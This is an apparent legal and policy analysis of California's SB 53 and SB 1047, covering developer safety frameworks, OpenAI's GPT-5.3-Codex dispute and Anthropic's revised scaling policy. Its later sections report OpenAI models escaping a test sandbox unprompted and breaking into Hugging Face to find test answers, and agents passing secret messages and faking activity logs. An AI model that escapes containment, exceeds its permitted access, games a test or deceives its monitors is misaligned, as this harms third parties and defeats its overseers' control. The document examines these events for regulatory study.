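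The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5. It first obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could limit information to their friends while letting apps used by those friends collect it. Facebook accepted an order that banned further misrepresentations, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the order. SB 53 allows a penalty for the first violation, but its cap makes a payment close to Facebook's very unlikely.

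Deception law would also be poorly suited to enforcing AI frameworks. The FTC would have to argue that a promise about biological testing could affect consumers' choices, even though most people at risk from a pathogen have never bought anything from the developer. Under SB 53, the state can enforce the promise whether or not it mattered to any customer.

A closer model is California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003. It requires commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy, and makes it unlawful to break that policy either knowingly and wilfully or "negligently and materially". SB 53 similarly requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but its compliance duty has no such test of fault.

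### Research on management-based regulation

Frontier AI frameworks are more like the safety plans that governments require from food processors and chemical plants than like privacy policies, which are mainly promises to customers. Coglianese and Lazer named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The regulator requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them and, in most cases, follow that plan, rather than telling the firm which equipment to use or limiting the harm it causes.

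They argued that this works best when firms differ too widely or change too quickly for a single technical rule to suit them all, and when the regulator cannot easily measure the harm. An inspector cannot see bacteria on a carcass, and meat may have to leave the plant before lab results arrive. American meat plants must therefore identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each one, and record whether they stay within it.

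*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends the same approach for AI because the technology is varied and changes quickly. Harm from AI is even harder to measure than bacteria on a carcass.

Coglianese and Lazer also modelled the firm's incentives. Writing a plan costs money, and only afterwards does the firm learn what it would gain or lose by carrying the plan out. If the plan turns out to be profitable, the firm will follow it anyway. If not, a firm that cares only about money will follow it when

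cost of carrying out the plan < probability of a penalty × size of the penalty.

Suppose the ten-day test costs $300,000, including the delay. If the company expects a 1 in 5 chance that the state will discover a breach and win the full $1 million, the expected penalty is $200,000 and it will skip the test. If protected whistleblowers raise the chance to 1 in 2, the expected penalty is $500,000 and the company will run the test. For a leading model, though, a few days' delay could easily cost more than $1 million, and then even certain detection would not be enough to make the company run the test.

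The evidence from other industries is encouraging but mixed. Coglianese and Lazer reported that Salmonella in American meat and poultry fell by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, after the government required safety plans. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, but that period began five years before the first of the two federal planning rules for chemical accidents, in 1992. Massachusetts required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, and use of those chemicals fell by 41 per cent in the 1990s. Toxic emissions there also fell faster than the national average, but so did emissions in many nearby states with no comparable law.

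A stronger study, *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007), compared about 31,000 factories across the country, making use of the fact that 14 states had adopted such planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. It found that releases fell further at the factories these laws covered. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programmes affected toxic releases. Still, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash doubted that the benefits were large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on this approach.

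These findings are only a rough guide to AI. A factory that uses less solvent saves money, which helps explain why about 80 per cent of surveyed Massachusetts plants carried out at least some of their projects even though the law did not require it. An AI developer that delays a model for more testing usually loses money, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Coglianese and Lazer thought the government has to check both the quality of the plan and whether the firm follows it in such cases.

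Checking a company's own plan takes expertise as well as staff. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it regulated, but many of them could not judge whether a plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, mostly because the plant had not fully analysed its hazards. California has no inspectors inside AI companies. The legislature's analysis put the cost of Justice Department staff to enforce SB 53 in the "low hundreds of thousands of dollars at a minimum", which would pay for perhaps one or two lawyers.

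However, the state has very few frameworks to read. Regulators do not approve plans in advance partly because they may have thousands of sites to cover, and that reason does not apply to frontier AI.

### Will companies promise less?

A company that has to keep its promises has a reason to make fewer of them. Coglianese and Lazer illustrated the problem with a firm that sees a 10 per cent chance of finding a way to save $1 million if it studies its operations. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will go ahead if it costs less than that. Now add a 10 per cent chance that the study will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the government will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value becomes

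0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000,

and the firm prefers not to look. If it has to look, it has a reason to leave expensive discoveries out of its plan.

An AI developer can respond in the same way by replacing "ten working days" with "appropriate external testing". It may also set up committees and write documents that satisfy the law without changing how it builds models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies put AI ethics into practice, calls this "symbolic compliance" and warns that courts may accept the paperwork as evidence of diligence.

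One answer is that SB 53 requires a large developer to address all ten subjects. Lawfare points out that this forces transparency on companies that had not followed the best safety practices. Coglianese and Lazer likewise concluded that a duty to follow plans needs at least some requirements for the planning itself. But a list of subjects mainly stops a company from promising nothing, and does much less to stop it from weakening a promise, for example by cutting the testing it promises from ten days to two.

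Publication gives companies a reason to promise more. Massachusetts kept its factories' plans secret, whereas anyone can compare two AI frameworks and ask why one company tests for ten days and another for two. Customers, recruits and investors may care about the answer. The best-known American experiment with public comparison is the Toxics Release Inventory, which has made factories disclose their emissions since 1988. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) found evidence that homebuyers respond to pollution levels, but little systematic analysis of whether disclosure rules work. AI frameworks are also harder to compare than emissions, because each company picks its own tests and thresholds, and there is no common measure like the amount of lead a factory emits.

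The low penalty also weakens the objection. If $1 million is too little to make a company keep an expensive promise, it is also unlikely to deter the company from making one. If a court counted each day as a separate violation, companies would have more reason to keep such promises, but also more reason to avoid making them.

Even without SB 53, competition could lead AI companies to weaken their promises, which was part of the case for the bill. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one company weakens its voluntary standards, its rivals come under pressure to follow. A fair assessment of SB 53 would therefore compare the promises companies make under the law with those they would have made and kept under that pressure without it.

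SB 53 makes such a retreat more visible by requiring a published justification, and the ban on misleading statements should apply to that justification. If a company cuts its testing from ten days to two and says the longer test added nothing, but internal emails show it wanted to beat a rival to market, the Attorney General could sue over the explanation even though the cut was lawful.

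## Disputes over whether developers kept to their frameworks

The first prominent accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had deployed a new coding model without safeguards its own policy required. OpenAI replied that the policy was ambiguous.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and its "High" rating

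OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, on 5 February. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution, its first release at that level. OpenAI had no proof that the model could automate serious attacks, but could not rule that out. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three sets of hacking tests and had solved 12 of 15 scenarios on a simulated network.

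A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four safeguards for a High cybersecurity rating: strong security controls, protection against misuse by outsiders, protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", and work on cyberdefence. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by disabling the software that monitors it.

The dispute was about the misalignment entry, which concerns OpenAI's own use of its models. The company could therefore have violated it without releasing GPT-5.3-Codex to anyone.

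OpenAI was monitoring internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, but only after the fact. It conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which its staff must show that safeguards are good enough. It then added a note saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to the note, OpenAI had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability.

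The Midas Project rejected both parts of this defence, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the episode "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

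OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Was the wording ambiguous?

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the table's risk column, next to the danger that a model might get past OpenAI's monitoring. If each safeguard exists to counter the risk beside it, it makes sense to require it only where that risk is present. OpenAI also calls the safeguards "guidelines" in the framework, and its process for choosing them starts with how harm could come about in the particular deployment.

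But the safeguards column has no such condition. Another table in the framework calls for a misalignment report whenever a model rates High in any tracked category. The entry's placement weakens it as evidence, because it is in a row about long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", and OpenAI could say that it assumes an autonomous model.

The critics have a better argument in the framework's guidance on Safeguards Reports. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to make that claim in a report, rather than use it as a reason not to write one.

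Nathan Calvin, who had explained SB 1047's August amendments, now worked for Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors. He said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him, and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. I think they overstate how clear the criteria are, given the phrase in the risk column, but their reading is the better one.

### Applying SB 53 to the dispute

The Attorney General would first have to show that in February the Preparedness Framework was the framework SB 53 required OpenAI to have. OpenAI wrote it in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. Nolan reported its commitments as legally binding, and OpenAI reportedly based its defence on the wording and the model's abilities rather than arguing that the document was voluntary. If it was the required framework, the result depends on how a court reads the disputed entry.

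| Question | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the misalignment safeguards? | A High cybersecurity rating and large-scale internal use | Both of those, plus long-range autonomy |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex meet the trigger? | Yes, on OpenAI's own rating | Unclear, since OpenAI had only indirect tests of autonomy |
| Did OpenAI have the safeguards? | Apparently not | It didn't need them unless the model was autonomous |
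| Did it break the duty to comply? | Probably | Probably not, or the state could not prove it |
| Did it mislead people about compliance? | Possibly, unless the mistake was honest and reasonable | Probably not |

Under the critics' interpretation, the state could prove most of its case from the system card. There, OpenAI rated the model High, described a "large-scale monitoring system" covering all internal use of Codex with its standard tools, and admitted that the monitoring fell short.

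If OpenAI's reading is right, the state would need evidence about the model itself, and that evidence is mixed. OpenAI wrote that its hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

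Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should lose even on its own reading of the framework. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, so he argued that it should have treated the model as autonomous for the same reason. This is a good argument about consistency, but it would be harder to win with in court, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment" of the evidence and has no general rule that an ability counts as present until tests exclude it.

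The exception for honest, reasonable mistakes could cover OpenAI's statement that it had complied, particularly because OpenAI disclosed the problem with the wording on the day of the release.

OpenAI could easily have avoided most of this risk. SB 53 would have let it add the autonomy condition to the safeguards column before using the model widely, and publish the change afterwards. OpenAI instead called its note a clarification, which spared it from conceding that the old text required more but left that text in force.

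Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI was in trouble because it had made a fairly specific promise and then been honest about its monitoring. A company that had promised "appropriate" safeguards and described them less candidly would have been much harder to accuse.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Nineteen days after OpenAI's release, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic removed earlier language that described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, write that this language implied a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

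The company gave two main reasons. Less careful rivals might take the lead if it stopped alone. The old policy had also given it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Coglianese and Lazer modelled much the same problem with the firm that prefers not to study its own operations.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some stricter ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry. These included security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months.

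Williams and Freund at first disliked the change to Anthropic's policy but came to accept it, partly because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They had never thought a pause was likely. A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Other readers had taken the promise more seriously. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

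SB 53 probably required nothing of Anthropic here, because Anthropic (2026) treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as "voluntary" and keeps its legal framework separate.

Even if the promise to pause had been in the framework that SB 53 requires, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the revised text and its reasons for the change, which it did anyway.

If a model had crossed the threshold before Anthropic revised its framework, the company would have been legally required to pause. It could then have amended the framework and resumed work, perhaps the next day. SB 53 therefore enforces a promise to pause only for as long as the company wants to keep it, and a company is most likely to change its mind when a pause would be expensive.

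A company would still risk breaking the ban on misleading statements if it privately decided not to pause but kept telling the public it would.

Anthropic's new policy goes further than the law in one respect, because the company has promised to publish its Risk Reports, with redactions. Williams and Freund note that the contents of these reports look broadly similar to the quarterly summaries SB 53 requires, which the state keeps confidential.

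### Had OpenAI reached its "Critical" level?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Several specialists argued that at least one of these models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) collected their views in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*

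A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

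Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models crossed the threshold because they had worked alone over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how its threshold worked.

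Johnston also saw that OpenAI could argue that "all severity levels" requires more serious flaws than the ones the models used, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. The critics have a better case under the second test, which does not contain that phrase. OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was new, since the models relied partly on stolen passwords or keys, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

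OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level but promised a technical report after a review. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. It did not explain why the breach fell short of the definition of Critical or separately mention the unreleased model that had taken part.

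In the same post, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the breach. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and said its largest planned run was still on hold. Some training of Astra continued under the new controls.

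Whether this counted as a halt also depends on wording. OpenAI promised to stop only until it had *specified* adequate safeguards, which is easier than having them all in place, and it could say that the new security requirements were the specification. But the framework also requires a Critical model to have sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and in mid-August 2026 it was still promising the update.

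### The promises that moved out of the legal framework

By the time of the breach, the Preparedness Framework was no longer OpenAI's most important document under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) had announced a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, and in that document it describes the new framework as the company's framework under California's law.

OpenAI's highest cybersecurity tier repeats the Critical definition almost word for word but omits the promise to halt development. OpenAI commits instead to not deploying a model if its remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It also says that a model whose risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development". The Attorney General could argue that this rules out further development of a model with unacceptable risk, but that is an inference and much weaker than the original promise.

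In the new framework, the tier that corresponds to High also does not require the safeguard at issue in February, specific protections against misalignment during large-scale internal use. The developer promises "appropriate safety mitigations" for all models the framework covers, but the framework applies to internal use only "in some cases".

Even if the specialists were right that a model had reached Critical, OpenAI probably broke a voluntary promise rather than a legal one. Nolan reported the Preparedness Framework's commitments as binding in February but described the framework as voluntary in July. The state could argue that the older Preparedness Framework's promises are still part of the legal framework, because OpenAI said the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because OpenAI also wrote that the Preparedness Framework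 covers practices beyond what the law requires.

The move also affects the February dispute. Johnston told Nolan that the models in the breach clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI should have had the misalignment safeguards by its own interpretation. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI might answer that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment". But from 28 May, that argument would mostly have been about a voluntary policy.

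OpenAI may have had good reasons for a separate document. The new framework also serves as a public summary for European regulators, and a company can experiment more freely with a policy that carries no penalties. Anthropic made the same division, so both companies now keep their most detailed promises about dangerous models largely outside the document that California can enforce.

### How common is the retreat?

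The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, regularly publishes an AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, a panel of independent experts graded nine AI companies on several areas of safety and security (Future of Life Institute, 2026). According to KQED, the index found that four of the companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain red lines.

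The institute has a position on pauses, and its index grades companies but doesn't determine whether they legally broke each promise. Still, the finding fits what executives have said. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested no company could slow down alone without action by regulators.

California may be able to make the promises in companies' frameworks more precise. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the state still has choices to make in implementing SB 53, including how detailed frameworks should be. A rule requiring companies to state what triggers each safeguard would have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but it would not have stopped a company from rewriting the trigger or moving it to another document.

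### Who decides whether a model has crossed the line

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, judges whether a model has reached a threshold and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. When OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it cited the group's judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

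This arrangement could affect what the state has to prove in court. If a company promises to act when a model can do something dangerous, a judge can hear evidence about the model's capabilities. But if the promise depends on the company's own experts deciding that the model has those capabilities, the state may have to show that they reached that decision or acted in bad faith. OpenAI's framework defines its thresholds by what a model can do but leaves the Safety Advisory Group to decide whether a model has reached them.

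Internal reviewers sometimes slow a company down. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Zico Kolter of the board's safety committee as saying that the committee's requests for more information had delayed a model. But the campaign worried that the nonprofit's oversight was less independent than the restructuring agreements intended. In July, OpenAI broke up the team that had assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work by subject among senior staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* found no proof that this affected the decisions in August, but noted that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

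OpenAI's strongest outside critics cannot enforce SB 53. The Midas Project can publish an accusation but cannot sue for a penalty under the law. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from 14 other states wrote to OpenAI in August about its failure to secure the test environment, but California's Attorney General, who can enforce it, did not join them.

California's Attorney General does not appear to have sought a penalty from any company under SB 53 by early December 2026, but could be investigating privately. Until a case reaches court, companies' own interpretations of their frameworks will usually prevail.

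## What the redesign gave up

SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General not only hold a company to its own document but also ask a court to block the release of a dangerous model. It would also have required developers to be able to switch their models off. SB 53, which AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called the "weaker sequel", includes neither rule, but it lets the state seek a penalty before anyone has been hurt. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows fairly well what each law could do.

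### The two laws side by side

This table compares the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 with SB 53 as enacted, which AGORA reproduces.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release, and no internal use beyond training and evaluation, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
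| Signed filing | A yearly statement of compliance to the Attorney General | None |
| Court orders | Injunctions, declarations and damages | Not mentioned, though other laws may allow them |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
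| Regulator | A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models | No new body |

SB 1047 also required yearly outside audits, and it required a developer to state the rules in its protocol objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what triggered one of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Under SB 1047, writing the trigger that unclearly could itself have been a violation.

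### The ban on dangerous models

Suppose a company's testers find that a new model helps novices plan a biological attack, and that its filters miss one in five requests for such help. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court to stop the release by arguing that the risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the company may release the model if its framework allows it to, as long as it summarises the assessment honestly.

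The ban also covered a company's own use of its models, for example to write software or run experiments. SB 53 leaves limits on internal use to the company's framework.

The state would have had trouble enforcing the ban before a release. A developer did not have to file its first statement of compliance until 30 days after it began using or offering the model, so the Attorney General might have learned about the filters only after the release. The state would also have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, probably against the company's experts. The ban would therefore have mostly affected decisions inside companies, where lawyers would have had to ask before each release whether the risk was unreasonable, and a senior officer would soon afterward have had to sign a statement that depended on their answer.

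The legislature exempted training and "reasonable evaluation" from the ban because a company has to build and test a model to find out whether it is dangerous. But OpenAI discovered that a test can be dangerous too.

### The shutdown duty

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model itself and all modified or unmodified copies under the developer's control. The developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail when it would do this. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, for example, if a power company relied on the model.

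SB 1047's shutdown duty did not extend to copies of a model that other people had downloaded. A developer that published its weights would have had to switch off only its own servers.

SB 1047's shutdown duty would have added little for a chatbot that runs in a few data centres, because a company can already turn off its own machines. The duty matters more for agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own. A company may run thousands of agents at once, and to stop them all it needs to know where each one is running and which passwords it holds. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, but a company can do that without having built a way to shut down its agents. The July 2025 draft included a rule on shutdown, but the Assembly privacy committee's analysis stressed that it was "a disclosure requirement only", and the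 final law dropped it.

### Court orders, damages and a board

SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a civil penalty. SB 1047 listed injunctions, declarations, compensation, punitive damages and legal fees. It would also have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. A court could have made a whole group of companies pay if the group had structured itself to escape liability unreasonably, for example by training its models in a subsidiary with no assets.

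The August 2024 amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division but kept a Board of Frontier Models, with seats for specialists in AI safety, weapons and infrastructure security, among others. The bill barred members from having a financial stake in any company the board regulated. The board would have approved regulations updating the compute thresholds but would not have policed developers.

SB 53 divides the work among existing offices and sends incident reports to an office that also handles earthquakes and wildfires. The redesign therefore gave up a permanent group of specialists who could have told the other offices when a rule no longer fit the technology.

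### Penalties for a $200 million model

SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would have been:

- first violation: 0.10 × $200 million = $20 million
- each later violation: 0.30 × $200 million = $60 million.

Three violations could have cost the developer $140 million under SB 1047, compared with $3 million under SB 53. The gap widens as training costs rise. For a $2 billion training run, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $200 million under SB 1047, while it would still be $1 million under SB 53.

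But after August 2024, the state could obtain these large penalties only after harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 has no such condition.

| Violation by the developer of the $200 million model | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| It skips a promised test, and nothing goes wrong | No civil penalty, but a court order is possible | Up to $1 million |
| It skips the test, and the model damages a customer's systems | Up to $20 million, plus damages | Up to $1 million |
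| It does the same again, with the same result | Up to $60 million, plus damages | Up to $1 million |

The harm could be less than a critical harm, such as ordinary property damage, so the state would not have had to wait for a catastrophe.

Which law would have deterred a company more depends on how dangerous the violation was. The company in the earlier example puts its expected penalty under SB 53 for skipping a test at $500,000. Under SB 1047, it would have reached the same figure if it saw a 1 in 40 chance that skipping the test would lead to harm and a successful lawsuit, since $20 million ÷ 40 = $500,000. SB 1047 would have deterred the company more than SB 53 does only if it saw a higher chance than that.

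SB 53 is therefore better at punishing paperwork failures and breaches that cause no harm, while SB 1047 would have been better at punishing recklessness. SB 1047 would have required companies to report more kinds of incident, but a company that failed to report one would usually have faced no civil penalty unless that failure caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1 million just for failing to report a critical safety incident.

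### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the open internet. Without being told to, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

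The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. There were no reports of physical injuries.

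At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported the remark, along with a later statement from the office that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

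1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. The breach injured nobody, so it makes no difference whether the agents reached any weights.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The damage to Hugging Face was nowhere near the scale that SB 53's definition requires.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI plainly lost control, but again nobody was injured.
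4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Deception is the only kind of incident that can count without actual harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the conditions for deception soon after the breach. They were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to solve the task, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to prove, but they came out after Snow had spoken.

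The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI. It applies only to deception, and only when the test was designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exception is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries was far from mass casualties. They also pointed out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage, so greater hacking skill alone cannot meet the condition. The state could answer that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from human control, and that these models had done both at once. It would still have to connect the breach to a risk of 50 casualties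 or $1 billion in damage. Snow's reading was reasonable on 10 August, but the faked logs made it less clearly right.

Arnold and Llerena had a more basic objection to the definition. Often nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, until someone investigates. Yet a company has to report to the state only after it has settled those questions, although the reports are meant to help the state answer them.

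Much of this gap came from late changes to SB 53. The text of 8 July 2025 counted as an incident any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". It also counted any deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it, whether or not the deception showed greater catastrophic risk. Under that version, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach. The report could still have been very short, since SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use.

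### The same facts under SB 1047

SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways:

- a model acts on its own, other than at a user's request
- the model's weights escape, or someone steals, leaks or misuses them
- technical or administrative controls fail critically
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or enable a critical harm.

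The breach fits two of these, because the agents attacked a company nobody had asked them to attack and the sandbox failed. The state would not have had to prove injury or deception.

The state would have had to prove that the breach increased the risk of a critical harm, which for a cyberattack meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were looking for test answers and went nowhere near a power grid. The state could have replied that hundreds of skilled hacking agents, with their filters off, had attacked a real company for more than two days without anyone at OpenAI knowing. The state's argument is stronger, but OpenAI would still have had a defence.

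Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report it. Reporting the attack itself would have brought little benefit, because OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. An earlier report might have been more valuable. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report, starting when they knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI might therefore have had to tell the state before the agents reached Hugging Face, but only if its staff had seen those signs and understood them.

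SB 1047's other rules would have helped less than its supporters suggest. The ban on dangerous models exempted evaluation. The Attorney General could have argued that testing hacking agents in a sandbox they could escape was not a "reasonable" evaluation, but OpenAI would have replied that it had to remove the filters to learn what the models could do. An off switch would not have helped much either, since OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

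The state's best claim would have come from the duties that applied before training. A developer had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate measures against unreasonable risks, and its protocol had to manage risks throughout the model's life, including testing. If OpenAI had contained or monitored its agents carelessly, it could have broken those duties. Because the agents stole credentials and got into another company's systems, the state could probably also have sought the larger penalties.

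### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California still pursued OpenAI under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

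The heading of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance interferes with a right shared by a whole community, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. Bonta claims that OpenAI endangered anyone with an internet-connected computer by using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled the tests.

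The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 penalizes such a failure only if the policy is part of the framework the law requires. A breach of SB 53 could support the lawsuit indirectly, as an "unlawful" business practice.

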